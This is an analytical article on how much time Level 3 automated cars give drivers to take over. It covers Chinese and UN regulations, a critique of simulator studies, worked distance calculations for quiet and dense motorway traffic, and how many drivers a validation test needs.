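China published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, the standard turns a recommended standard from 2024 into a legal condition for selling passenger and goods vehicles. It does not cover automatic parking.

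In CCTV News' *L3、L4级自动驾驶，离我们还有多远？* (2026) ("how far away are Level 3 and Level 4 automated driving?"), Xiong Lu of Tongji University says a Level 3 car must have a driver monitoring system and must give the driver ten seconds to take over in dangerous situations that the car can't handle. Xiong also gives a target accident rate for the system of about one in 10,000 hours of driving, roughly that of ordinary cars.

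Xiong's description doesn't specify when the ten seconds end. If they end when the car begins to stop itself, the requirement matches UN Regulation No. 157. If they end when the car would reach the hazard, a car travelling at 120 km/h must detect a stationary hazard 333 metres away, which is much harder when a vehicle ahead blocks the view. A manufacturer has to check which meaning the clause itself intends before designing for ten seconds.

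An earlier draft also covered drivers who don't respond. According to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026), the car would have to use a "minimal risk strategy" that could move it to a place where it doesn't obstruct traffic and stop it there. For a car in a middle lane, this is harder than braking in a straight line, and the car needs the same gaps in traffic that a human driver would.

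### UN Regulation No. 185

The newest UN rules apply to Level 3 and above and aren't limited to lane keeping on motorways. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved them in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that they would enter into force in about a month, but Regulation No. 185 will take longer. In the formal treaty notice, dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of the parties object, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027.

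The new regulation instead requires manufacturers to present a safety case, which Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes as a set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. They must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

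Neither the official summaries nor the latest proposed amendments give the driver, whom the regulation calls the "fallback user", a fixed number of seconds to take over. A manufacturer will probably have to argue that the time is long enough for its own car and the roads where the system works. This could produce better time budgets than a single number would, because the manufacturer has to consider its own drivers and traffic. It could also produce worse ones if an approval authority accepts a poor argument, since there is no minimum.

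In September and October 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council asked for several changes to how the car hands over control. The summaries on GlobalAutoRegs include these:

- If there is too little time for a handover, the car should stop safely by itself instead of starting one.
- If the driver isn't suitably engaged when the available time runs out, the car should end the handover and stop.
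- The warning should become stronger if the driver doesn't respond within the expected time.
- An early notice telling the driver to get ready should not count as the start of the handover.
- The car should reduce its own control gradually as the driver takes over, and increase it again if the car begins to respond unsafely.

The five sponsors argue that the existing text doesn't clearly define when a handover begins. A manufacturer could then count a gentle notice a minute before an exit as the start, even if the firm request came only a few seconds before the exit. Under the proposed change, a car could still give an early notice, but the time budget would start with the firm request.

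These are still proposals. The working group that will consider amendments is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its final drafts are due by January 2029.

The United States has no equivalent minimum. Global Technical Regulation No. 26, a parallel set of global rules, would apply there only if the government turned it into national law. In May 2026, Inside Global Tech reported that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. The US road safety agency is instead updating its voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027.

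### Level 3 cars in late 2026

It is hard to name a Level 3 car that a private buyer can definitely order new. Kelley Blue Book's *Level 3 Autonomy in a Car Quick Facts* listed only Mercedes-Benz, BMW and Honda as having such cars on the road in 2025, all with limited availability. At least two of the three seem to have reduced or ended their offerings since then.

| System | Top speed with the system on | Time for the driver | Position in 2026 |
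| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mercedes Drive Pilot | 95 km/h in Germany, 64 km/h in the US | 10 s | Reportedly paused for the facelifted S-Class and EQS |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | 60 km/h in Germany | At least 10 s if approved under UN Regulation No. 157 | Apparently discontinued |

The website Safe Self Drive is the source for the reported Mercedes pause and the ten-second warning, and it also mentions low demand. In April, S&P Global Mobility (2026) referred to BMW's "former" Personal Pilot L3 and described BMW and Mercedes as turning to cheaper systems that the driver must supervise. GreenCars (2026) stated early in the year that no consumer car on sale anywhere could drive itself without a person watching. However, EVKX's *Automated-Driving Systems in the Real World* (2026) still lists both systems as in production. S&P's account is more convincing, but availability may differ by country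 and model year, and cars already sold may still have the feature.

S&P Global reports that General Motors plans to let drivers take their eyes off the road in 2028, and that Stellantis has paused its Level 3 programme because of cost and technical difficulties. In China, Xiong expects Level 3 cars to reach the market once the new standard applies in 2027.

In *GM, Honda Among Automakers Pushing Toward Level 3 Eyes-Off Driving*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith says Level 3 is hard to build partly because the car has to recognise that it needs help and then keep driving until the driver takes over, for "minimum 6 seconds, probably much more". Smith thinks it makes more sense for regulators to allow Level 4 under a wide enough set of conditions. This argument is somewhat persuasive, because a car that can drive safely for ten seconds past its limit and then find a place to stop already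 has much of what Level 4 requires.

### Whether heavy traffic earns the driver more time

Paragraph 5.4 of UN Regulation No. 157 gives the driver the same ten seconds on an empty motorway as in rush hour. Neither Xiong's account of the Chinese standard nor the published summaries of UN Regulation No. 185 mention a longer time for denser traffic. The requirement for "sufficient time" would let an approval authority ask for more, and a manufacturer can offer it, but the regulation gives no method for deciding how much time to add for traffic.

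A fixed minimum is defensible because the car keeps its distance and avoids collisions throughout the ten seconds. Traffic therefore doesn't reduce the time the driver has, as a wreck ahead does in a simulator. A driver who isn't sure whether the next lane is free can leave the car in control and keep looking.

But drivers may not use the time that way. Those in Wan and Wu's experiment acted promptly even when they had a minute. Under the UN regulation, a driver who does this can end the car's protection long before the ten seconds are over. Extending the wait to twelve or fifteen seconds in heavy traffic would not help that driver. A stricter check before the car hands over control might help, for example by requiring a look at the mirrors as well as the road. The autumn proposals on Regulation No. 185 go partway towards this, because they would require the driver to show an appropriate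 response to the handover and would count looks at several relevant areas.

So far, manufacturers have limited the difficulty of a takeover mainly by restricting where the system works. When Mercedes made its first US sales, Fortune (2024) reported that drivers could use Drive Pilot in heavy traffic jams, in daylight and on certain motorways in California and Nevada. The surrounding traffic was dense but slow. At 64 km/h, a car travels 178 metres in ten seconds and needs another 40 to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, the same ten seconds and braking take 524 metres in total, and if nobody responds, the car may have to find a gap between much faster vehicles.

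## How to calculate a time budget

The seven seconds common in laboratories and the ten seconds in UN Regulation No. 157 stay the same whatever the traffic. A designer who wants a number for a particular car and road can calculate one in four steps:

1. Predict the takeover time in that situation, for a slow driver as well as an average one.
2. Add a buffer long enough for the manoeuvre that follows, including any braking or waiting for a gap.
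3. Convert the total into metres at the car's speed, and compare it with the distance that the rules require.
4. Compare the larger of these two distances with how far ahead the car can detect the limit. If the car detects the limit too late, it has to slow down or deal with it without the driver.

An adaptive budget repeats the first two steps for every takeover, using whatever data the car has about the traffic and the driver. Several research groups have proposed ways to do this, and their methods differ most in how they handle the buffer.

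### How long the buffer should be

In a 2022 experiment, Tanshi and Söffker gave 70 drivers a time budget of seven seconds in eight simulated scenarios and judged it suitable for three of them. In one of the three, drivers travelling at 130 km/h encountered a stationary car blocking their lane and took over after 3.15 seconds on average. Tanshi and Söffker subtract this from seven, which leaves 3.85 seconds for the lane change. The same subtraction gives 3.0 seconds for a motorway exit and 3.7 seconds for a turn at a junction.

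These figures depend on the time budget set in the experiment, so they don't measure how long the manoeuvres took. If the budget had been eight seconds and drivers had taken over equally fast, the subtraction would have given 4.85 seconds for the same lane change.

Tanshi and Söffker also argue that seven seconds was too long for the five simpler scenarios, where drivers responded late or erratically. The only three crashes happened in these scenarios, and they attribute the crashes to delayed responses. But all three drivers crashed on their first drive, so inexperience could explain the crashes just as well, and a shorter warning would hardly have helped.

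*An Adaptive Time Budget Adjustment Strategy Based on a Take-Over Performance Model* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared buffers of three, four, five and six seconds for drivers tired by having too little to do. Liang and colleagues report in their paper on adaptive budgets that every takeover succeeded and that drivers liked the four-second buffer best, but their review instead describes four seconds as the shortest buffer that met a preset limit on collisions. Either way, a designer can reasonably treat four seconds as the minimum for an ordinary manoeuvre.

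The review also gives a longer estimate. Liang and colleagues subtracted the typical takeover time from the recommended budget in each of ten experiments and found an average buffer of 6.0 seconds. Without one experiment that recommended a budget of 15 seconds, the average falls to 5.3 seconds. The average also depends on which budgets the researchers chose to test.

### Variable budgets against a fixed seven seconds

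Tanshi and Söffker (2024), in *A quantitative model of takeover request time budget for conditionally automated driving*, tested whether a car could give less than seven seconds when the scene is simple or the driver has practised. Their 83 young drivers read or proofread on a mounted screen and met three situations in varying order:

- a stationary car on a motorway at 130 km/h, with another vehicle approaching in the next lane
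- a motorway exit at 50 km/h
- a right turn off a country road at 80 km/h, with a pedestrian and a cyclist in the side road.

Tanshi and Söffker gave one group of drivers a time budget of seven seconds on every drive. The other two groups had five or six seconds on the first drive and four on later drives. One of these two groups also saw a picture on a head-up display showing the reason for the request. The researchers set the shorter budgets by rounding the average takeover times from their earlier work and adding one or two seconds for the manoeuvre.

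All nine crashes happened in the groups with shorter time budgets, eight of them at the stationary car. At the junction, more than 60% of the drivers in these groups failed to make the turn, compared with fewer than 5% of those who had seven seconds.

If the groups were equal in size, about nine drivers in each met the stationary car on their first drive. Among those without the picture, five crashed when they had six seconds, and none crashed when they had seven. On later drives, drivers without the picture had only four seconds, and one of about 18 crashed. Practice therefore seems to have more than made up for having two seconds less. A designer should still plan for the first takeover, because most owners will get little practice.

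The experiment is a poor test of adaptive budgets in general because its budgets were so tight. An average takeover time plus one or two seconds leaves a slower driver with almost no buffer.

A display can make a takeover safer even if it delays the driver's first input. At the stationary car, drivers who saw the picture took over after 3.6 seconds on average, compared with 2.9 seconds for drivers with the same time budgets and no picture. Two drivers who saw the picture crashed, compared with six who did not see it.

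From these results Tanshi and Söffker derive a formula that adds up the demands on the driver.

| Part of the budget | Seconds |
| --- | --- |
| Reacting to the signal | Up to 0.3 |
| Driving experience | 1 for frequent drivers, 2 for the least experienced |
| Each relevant road user, including the obstacle | 1.9 |
| Each junction | 0.2 |
| Speed relative to the hazard | 0.25 up to 50 km/h, 0.5 up to 80 km/h, 1 up to 130 km/h |
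| Hand-held device | 2.7 |
| Practice, after the first takeover | −0.4 |

For the stationary car, an inexperienced driver gets 0.3 + 2 + (2 × 1.9) + 1 = 7.1 seconds. The result is close to seven because Tanshi and Söffker assumed that seven seconds was right and solved for the time per road user, rather than measuring it. A fixed time per vehicle also fits poorly with the Munich experiment, where doubling the traffic density barely changed the takeover time.

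The allowance for practice has no sound basis either. Tanshi and Söffker multiplied seven seconds by 0.053, the share of variation in takeover time that practice explains. That share doesn't measure how much practice changes takeover time, so the product is not a meaningful number of seconds.

The formula can also give dangerously low results. In one published example, it gives a practised driver 1.75 seconds to take over when leaving a motorway at 50 km/h. Average takeover times at the exit in the same experiment ranged from 2.6 to 4.0 seconds. The list of demands is still a useful checklist, but a designer shouldn't rely on the numbers.

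### The Delft experiment

Liang and colleagues asked drivers how much time they would have liked. They tested 57 people aged 18 to 72 in a fixed simulator at Delft University of Technology. The car drove itself at 100 km/h on a two-lane motorway until it was seven seconds from a crash site in its lane. Drivers then had to move left, pass it and return to the right-hand lane.

Each driver did this nine times, once for every combination of three traffic densities (0, 10 and 20 vehicles per kilometre) and three levels of a memory task. At the two harder levels, drivers watched a blue box change position and pressed a button when it returned to where it had been one or two steps earlier. The easiest level required no memory. Liang and colleagues varied the order of the nine scenarios and kept the time budget at seven seconds throughout.

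Denser traffic worsened all six measures. Drivers were less satisfied with how they had taken over, felt more at risk and wanted more time. They also braked harder, turned the wheel further and had a shorter minimum time to collision, although nobody crashed. A harder memory task significantly affected only satisfaction, perceived risk and minimum time to collision.

After each takeover, drivers moved a slider between −10 and +10 seconds to show how much less or more time they would have preferred. Adding the answer to seven gives the preferred budget, and subtracting the driver's takeover time from that gives the preferred buffer. The median preferred buffer was 6.35 seconds for drivers who took over quickly and 5.30 seconds for slower ones. Liang and colleagues turn this into a rule:

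- If the predicted takeover time is 3 seconds or less, time budget = predicted takeover time + 6.35 seconds.
- If it is more than 3 seconds, time budget = predicted takeover time + 5.30 seconds.

Compared with a fixed seven seconds, this rule reduced the average error against drivers' stated preferences by 13%.

Liang and colleagues also grouped the takeovers by the buffer drivers actually had. Drivers were most satisfied and perceived the least risk with a buffer of five to six seconds. Minimum time to collision and steering angle did not differ significantly between four and six seconds. They conclude that a buffer of five to six seconds is best and that a longer one adds little.

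### Problems with the Delft rule

Every driver in the experiment had the same seven-second budget, so the buffer was seven seconds minus the driver's takeover time. A driver had a six-second buffer only by acting within one second. Comparing long and short buffers therefore means comparing fast and slow drivers, and the fast drivers may have done better because they were more alert or had an easier situation.

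Traffic is a likely cause of the difference. *Predicting drivers' takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions* (Liang, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) uses the same experiment. In that study, traffic density was the strongest predictor of drivers' spare capacity, and drivers with less spare capacity took over later. The long buffers therefore probably came more often from empty roads, where takeovers were easier. To separate the effect of the time budget from the effect of traffic, an experimenter would have to randomly assign drivers different budgets in the same traffic.

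The experiment can't show that benefits level off after six seconds either. Hardly anyone can make a deliberate input in much less than a second, so six seconds was about the longest buffer possible. Even drivers with the longest buffers said, on average, that they wanted more time.

The rule also has a flaw where the time budget drops as the predicted takeover time rises. A driver with a predicted takeover time of 3.0 seconds gets 9.35 seconds, but one with a predicted time of 3.5 seconds gets only 8.80. The budget doesn't return to 9.35 seconds until the prediction reaches 4.05 seconds. Many takeover times fall in this range, and traffic can lengthen a driver's predicted time enough to cross the point where the budget drops. For the average takeover times in the Munich experiment, the rule gives 8.9 seconds on the empty road and 8.8 seconds in the densest traffic.

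Liang and colleagues' own data suggest a better rule. They fitted a straight line to the preferences:

preferred time budget = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds

This line has no jump, and it gives the Munich drivers 8.4 seconds without traffic and 9.2 seconds with it. It fits the data very well (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit). But the data describe groups of takeovers, and the line would fit individual drivers much less closely.

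The 13% improvement is less impressive than it sounds because drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds, so a longer fixed budget would also have come closer to their preferences. Liang and colleagues did not compare their rule with a fixed budget of, say, 8.5 seconds, which might have achieved most of the gain without any prediction. They also appear to have checked the rule on the same takeovers they used to derive it. Their published dataset, *Data underlying the research on driver takeover responses in conditionally automated driving* (2025), may allow others to make a fairer comparison.

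Finally, no driver experienced the adaptive budget. Drivers who ask for two more seconds after a tense lane change might use that time to keep reading. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this still needs testing.

It is also unclear which takeovers the rule suits. *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, 2026) limits adaptive budgets to planned, low-urgency takeovers, such as those for the end of a motorway zone, roadworks or bad weather, and leaves sudden hazards to the car. But the preferences come from drivers seven seconds away from a crash, which Liang and colleagues classify as highly urgent in their review. Drivers who have time to prepare for an exit may have quite different preferences.

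### What a car can know before the request

The car has to predict the takeover time before it issues the request, so it can only use information it already has. In their review, Liang and colleagues list six kinds of input and assess how well research supports each.

| Input | How the car gets it | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complexity of the situation | Radar, lidar, satellite positioning | Wide |
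| Features of the automation, such as the budget | System records | Wide |
| Hands and feet | Steering and pedal sensors | Wide |
| Driver's profile | Questionnaires, past drives | Moderate |
| Where the driver is looking | Cabin camera | Emerging |
| Mental state | Wearable sensors, such as a heart-rate monitor | Emerging |

Steering and pedal sensors are less useful than they appear in the table. Before the request, most Level 3 drivers have their hands and feet off the controls, so the sensors give nearly the same reading for everyone. After the request, the sensors can show that a driver is responding slowly. By then it is too late to lengthen the warning, but the car can still start braking.

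The camera is more promising, although it can fail in bad lighting or when a hand is in front of the face. *Drivers' visual-distracted take-over performance model and its application on adaptive adjustment* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2021) measured the share of time that a driver's face pointed towards another task. Its regression model relates this share to the time budget and the buffer, which is the budget minus the takeover time. The car could then choose a budget long enough to keep the buffer above a safe minimum. The model explains about 75% of the variation, but this is partly because a longer budget would usually mean a longer buffer even if the camera provided no useful information.

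Surrounding traffic is the easiest input to measure, but its effect on a particular driver is hard to predict. Wang, Xu and colleagues found in *Identifying factors affecting driver takeover time and crash risk* that the effects of traffic volume and warning length on takeover time varied between drivers, for reasons their data did not capture. An average correction for traffic will therefore be too small for some drivers.

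Models that predict individual takeover times are still weak. Liang and colleagues built one from 479 of the Delft takeovers.

| Information used | Average error | Variation explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 driver characteristics, such as age, driving experience and trust | 1.00 s | 1% |
| Perceived spare capacity | 0.94 s | 13% |
| Both | 0.94 s | 14% |

Age, experience and the other characteristics were almost useless for prediction by themselves. Spare capacity helped somewhat, but drivers reported it in a questionnaire after each takeover, too late for a real car to use. In the thesis, Liang added measures of where drivers looked and what they knew about the traffic, but these reduced the average error only to 0.88 seconds. Some of them, such as how soon drivers checked a side mirror, also come too late to set the budget.

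Other models appear more accurate because they predict something easier. Liang and colleagues cite one by Ayoub and colleagues (2022) with an average error of 0.5 seconds, but it predicts average takeover times from published experiments, which vary less than individual drivers' times. *DeepTake* sorts takeover times into three classes with 93% accuracy. The middle class runs from three to seven seconds, so a careful designer would have to allow seven seconds for every driver in that class.

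### What a wrong prediction costs

Predicting too short a takeover time is worse than predicting one that is too long. If the predicted time is five seconds and the driver needs three, the driver has two spare seconds and may be slightly annoyed. If the predicted time is three seconds and the driver needs five, the buffer shrinks by two seconds, or 56 metres at 100 km/h. A designer should therefore predict a time that nearly every driver can meet, even though the predictions will then be too long on average.

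The Delft results give a rough idea of the allowance needed. In Liang's thesis, the errors of the best model had a typical size (root mean square) of 1.12 seconds. If they followed an ordinary bell curve, one driver in a hundred would take at least

2.326 × 1.12 = 2.6 seconds

longer than predicted. A four-second buffer would shrink to 1.4 seconds for that driver, and a 5.3-second buffer to 2.7 seconds. Real takeover times have a long tail of slow responses, so the slowest drivers would probably have even less time.

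A car that always predicted the average time would have a typical error of about 1.31 seconds and need an allowance of 3.0 seconds. The best model shortens this allowance by only 0.4 seconds, or about 11 metres at 100 km/h, and it relies partly on information that a car would not have before the request. Until prediction improves a great deal, a designer gains more from choosing a cautious time for each type of situation than from predicting how long each driver will take.

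### A quiet road and a dense one

The Munich figures make it possible to work through two cases that differ only in traffic. In both, a wreck blocks the car's lane on a motorway, and the driver has to move into the next lane. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

- The car is travelling at 100 km/h and keeps that speed until the driver's first deliberate input.
- The driver is awake and has been using a mounted screen, with nothing in their hands.
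- Takeover times match those in Munich, although the cars there were travelling at 120 km/h.
- The times follow a log-normal curve, and the budget has to work for all but the slowest 1% of drivers.
- The lane change takes three seconds, which is brisk (a peak sideways acceleration of 2.4 m/s²) but controllable.
- On the quiet road, the next lane is empty.
- In dense traffic, the next lane has 20 vehicles per kilometre moving at 80 km/h. The driver first brakes to that speed at 3 m/s² and then has a usable gap alongside.

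| | Quiet road | Dense traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean takeover time | 2.57 s | 3.51 s |
| 99th percentile of takeover time | 5.8 s | 7.2 s |
| Distance before the first input | 162 m | 200 m |
| Braking from 100 to 80 km/h | None | 46 m |
| Changing lanes | 83 m | 67 m |
| **Total distance** | **245 m** | **313 m** |
| **Time budget at 100 km/h** | **8.8 s** | **11.3 s** |

Dense traffic adds 2.5 seconds, with 1.4 from the slower takeover and 1.1 from the braking. The slow driver in dense traffic needs about 12 seconds to finish. The time budget is shorter, at 11.3 seconds, because it assumes constant speed, while the car covers less ground once it has slowed down.

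If there is no gap in the next lane, the driver can still stop. Braking at 3.5 m/s² from 100 km/h takes 110 metres, so a driver who starts braking after 7.2 seconds stops 310 metres past the point of the request, only three metres short of the wreck. With so little margin, a designer would sensibly round the budget up to 12 seconds, or 333 metres.

The calculated time budget depends heavily on the assumptions. Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis found that drivers holding a device took about 1.26 times as long to take over, and that drivers were one second faster the second time they took over. The Munich averages cover three takeovers per driver, so a first takeover would probably take about 0.7 seconds longer than average, with a proportionally larger increase for slow drivers.

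| Change to the assumptions | Quiet road | Dense traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8.8 s, 245 m | 11.3 s, 313 m |
| Budget works for 95% of drivers instead of 99% | 7.5 s, 208 m | 9.8 s, 272 m |
| Driver is holding a phone | 10.3 s, 287 m | 13.1 s, 365 m |
| Driver's first takeover | 10.3 s, 287 m | 12.6 s, 351 m |

Neither budget includes separate time for understanding the traffic, because drivers do much of that while taking over and braking. But some of the distracted drivers in Kuehn and colleagues' simulator took longer than this to look at a mirror and the speedometer, so some drivers would probably change lanes within these budgets without checking properly.

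The other methods give quite different time budgets for the same two cases. The table uses the Munich averages as the predicted takeover times. For Tanshi and Söffker's formula, the table assumes an inexperienced driver and counts the wreck and, in dense traffic, the cars in front of and behind the gap.

| Method | Quiet road | Dense traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed budget | 7.0 s, 194 m | 7.0 s, 194 m |
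| Tanshi and Söffker's formula | 5.2 s, 144 m | 9.0 s, 250 m |
| Mean takeover time plus a 4-second buffer | 6.6 s, 183 m | 7.5 s, 209 m |
| Liang and colleagues' rule | 8.9 s, 248 m | 8.8 s, 245 m |
| Liang and colleagues' straight line | 8.4 s, 232 m | 9.2 s, 254 m |
| Slow driver plus time for the manoeuvre | 8.8 s, 245 m | 11.3 s, 313 m |

On the quiet road, Liang and colleagues' rule nearly matches the calculation for a slow driver. In dense traffic, it leaves such a driver only 1.6 seconds after the first input, but braking to 80 km/h alone takes 1.9 seconds.

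The third step is to compare these distances with the legal minimum. For a planned limit, UN Regulation No. 157 requires enough distance for ten seconds of driving followed by a stop. At 100 km/h with braking at 4 m/s², that is 278 + 96 = 374 metres, or 13.5 seconds as laboratory studies measure time budgets. This is more than any single case in the tables needs, but in dense traffic a driver who is both holding a phone and taking over for the first time would need about 413 metres.

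The legal distance is therefore a reasonable starting point for planned limits, and the calculation shows when to use a longer one. The rules set no minimum distance for a wreck that appears without warning, so what the car has to do depends on the fourth step.

### When the car detects the limit too late

Suppose a truck hides the wreck until the car is 120 metres away. At 100 km/h that leaves 4.3 seconds, about half of what the slow driver needs even on the quiet road. The car can gain time by braking as soon as it issues the request.

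| Braking from the moment of the request | Time until the car reaches the wreck | Speed at the wreck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4.3 s | 100 km/h |
| 2 m/s² | 5.4 s | 61 km/h |
| 3 m/s² | 6.9 s | 26 km/h |
| 3.5 m/s² | Stops 10 m short, after 7.9 s | – |

Light braking gives the driver only about one more second, but slightly firmer braking stops the car before it reaches the obstacle, so the driver no longer has a deadline. A car that has detected an obstacle with high confidence should therefore brake hard enough to stop without relying on the driver's response. If confidence is lower, the car can brake gently at first and harder as the evidence improves, although every second of gentle braking increases the deceleration it may need later.

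Braking is risky if the vehicle behind is too close, and a false detection makes the car slow down unnecessarily. Braking can also make the driver's lane change harder. If the car slows to 60 km/h while the next lane moves at 80 km/h, vehicles in that lane approach from behind at 20 km/h, and the driver has to judge their speed as well as find a gap.

The car can avoid some of these problems by slowing down before any takeover request. In the dense case, it was travelling 20 km/h faster than the lane the driver had to enter. At 80 km/h, the slow driver would have needed 7.2 seconds to take over and 3 seconds to change lanes, covering 227 metres in all. That is 86 metres less than at 100 km/h, and slowing down is probably cheaper than extending the sensor range by the same distance. It adds little travel time if the car does it only when the next lane is slow and crowded or when something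 blocks the car's view.

### Warning in two stages

A second way to gain time is to give the driver a notice before the takeover request. The driver should look up and get ready at the notice, then take over at the request. A car can issue a notice on weaker evidence than a request requires, such as traffic starting to slow ahead or roadworks on a map that may be out of date. A notice can't help when the car has no sign of a wreck until the last moment.

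Liang and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which drivers were most satisfied with seven seconds between the two signals. At that interval, they also took over well and had enough time to understand the situation. With nine seconds, they paid more attention to their other task again. A car at 100 km/h travels 194 metres in seven seconds, so the notice would come 439 metres before the wreck on the quiet road and 507 metres before it in dense traffic.

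A designer shouldn't give drivers less time after the firm request just because a notice comes first. Some drivers will miss or ignore the notice, and they still need the full 8.8 or 11.3 seconds. *Exploring the Timing of Disengagement From Nondriving Related Tasks in Scheduled Takeovers*, by Bai, Sun and colleagues, points out that even in planned takeovers with advance alerts, drivers can be at risk if they don't properly leave their other task. A car with a cabin camera could check whether the driver is still facing the screen a few seconds after the notice and, if so, issue the firm request earlier or start to slow down.

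Two stages are easier to justify when the car knows about the limit well in advance. For planned takeovers, *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) supports structured requests that combine several kinds of signal, and recommends adapting them to each driver's responses. For uncertain hazards, the designer has to weigh the extra time against the risk that drivers will stop looking up because of false notices.

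## How to test whether a budget is enough

The budgets of 8.8 seconds for the quiet motorway and 11.3 seconds for the dense one are predictions, because they combine takeover times from one experiment with an assumed manoeuvre. A manufacturer has to test a budget with real drivers before using it in a car. The test result depends as much on what counts as a failure and who takes part as on the budget.

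### Choosing a pass criterion

The simplest test of a time budget is whether anyone crashes, but that leaves out near misses. Nobody crashed in the Delft experiment, so crash counts alone would have shown no difference between empty and busy roads, even though drivers braked harder and wanted more time in denser traffic.

A stricter criterion is that nobody else has to brake hard. When a car changes lanes by itself, UN Regulation No. 157 limits the deceleration it may force on vehicles approaching from behind to 3.7 m/s², and a tester could hold human drivers to the same limit. Testers can also count how often the automation has to intervene. *The influence of a color themed HMI on trust and take-over performance* counted a takeover as successful if the automation did not have to brake, and the automation braked when the time to collision fell below two seconds.

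The most demanding criterion is that drivers do as well as people who never gave up control. Testing this requires a comparison group that drives manually in the same situation. *Takeover Quality*, by Doubek, Loosveld and colleagues, instead compares drivers with the best possible manoeuvre for each situation, as calculated by a computer. The 25 drivers braked and swerved considerably harder than that manoeuvre required, especially with short budgets. This method distinguishes a poor takeover from a hard situation, but it can't replace the comparison group because an attentive manual driver wouldn't match the computer either.

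Anyone comparing two groups has to decide beforehand how much worse one group can perform and still be acceptable. A small test can miss a large difference, so finding "no significant difference" doesn't show that the budget is enough. *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) provides figures for a worked example. On a Swedish test track, 48 Volvo employees followed a vehicle that pulled out three seconds before a stationary balloon car. Fifteen of them steered while adaptive cruise control managed the speed. The other 33 sat in a car that seemed to drive itself and received a takeover request either 9 or 18 seconds before the balloon car.

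| | Cruise control | Request at 9 s | Request at 18 s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drivers | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| Mean peak sideways acceleration | 2.1 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |

The published standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05 to 0.75 m/s² for the difference between nine seconds and cruise control, so drivers given nine seconds may swerve 2% to 36% harder. If the tester had decided to accept an increase of up to 20%, the nine-second budget would not pass without data from more drivers, while the 18-second budget would pass easily on this measure.

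### When a good score hides a bad takeover

The wrong behaviour can score well on a single measure. Suppose two drivers are travelling at 100 km/h and start to brake 111 metres, or four seconds, from a wreck. One brakes at 4 m/s² and the other at 8 m/s². Each has a car two seconds behind, whose driver reacts after 1.5 seconds.

| | Brakes at 4 m/s² | Brakes at 8 m/s² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum time to collision with the wreck | 2.7 s | 4.0 s |
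| Distance left after stopping | 15 m | 63 m |
| Braking that the following driver needs | 3.5 m/s² | 6.2 m/s² |

The second driver did much better on minimum time to collision but braked harder than the 3.7 m/s² limit, which only the first driver met. If a car were following one second behind the second driver, it would have to brake at 11.2 m/s² to avoid a collision, which is more than ordinary tyres can provide. In a simulator with no car behind, the second takeover would look very safe.

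Testers should therefore put a vehicle at a fixed distance behind the driver's car and fail any takeover that breaks the limit for either the wreck ahead or the vehicle behind. If they averaged the measures into one score, a driver who stayed well clear of the wreck could pass despite being hit from behind.

### How many drivers the test needs

Suppose a fraction *p* of all drivers would fail. The chance that *n* randomly chosen drivers all pass is

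(1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 would fail, the tester needs enough drivers to bring this chance down to 5% when *p* is 0.01:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99 = 298.1

That means 299 drivers, without a single failure. Smaller tests support much weaker conclusions.

| Drivers, with no failures | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 57 | 5.1% |
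| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A code of practice for driver assistance systems suggests that 20 successes out of 20 are enough to infer that 85% of drivers can cope. The arithmetic is right, but one driver in seven could still fail. None of the 57 drivers in the Delft experiment crashed, but even that result can't rule out a crash rate of one in twenty.

The budget also has to be much better than the target to have a fair chance of passing. If 1 in 200 drivers would fail, a test with 299 drivers has only a 22% chance of showing no failures. At 1 in 1,000, the chance rises to 74%. A tester who wants to allow one failure needs 473 drivers instead of 299, and must choose that rule before the test. If the tester adds drivers after the first failure until the result passes, the test no longer gives 95% confidence.

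These numbers apply to a single situation, so a test with 150 drivers on an empty road and 150 in dense traffic leaves a failure rate of up to 2% plausible in each. If money is short, it is better spent on testing in dense traffic, since a time budget that works there will probably work on the empty road too.

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 100 is good enough depends on what counts as a failure. If a failure means the car has to stop by itself, a manufacturer might accept that rate. If it means a crash, a fleet of 10,000 cars, each with one takeover a week, would have 5,200 crashes a year.

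### Nine takeovers by one driver

Recruiting 299 people is expensive, and testing fewer people several times each would cost less. The 57 Delft drivers, for example, produced 513 takeovers. But 513 successes would rule out a failure rate above 0.6% only if the takeovers were independent.

Repeated takeovers by the same driver are not independent, because a driver who is slow once will probably be slow again. In an extreme case, 5% of drivers always fail and the rest never do. The chance that a group of 57 drivers includes none who fail is then 0.95⁵⁷, or 5.4%, whether each driver takes over once or nine times.

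Real drivers are less consistent than that, so repetition adds some information. A common approximation is

effective number = total takeovers ÷ (1 + (takeovers per driver − 1) × r)

where *r* is the correlation between takeovers by the same driver. With an assumed correlation of 0.3, the 513 takeovers are worth about 151 independent ones, and the highest plausible failure rate is 2.0%.

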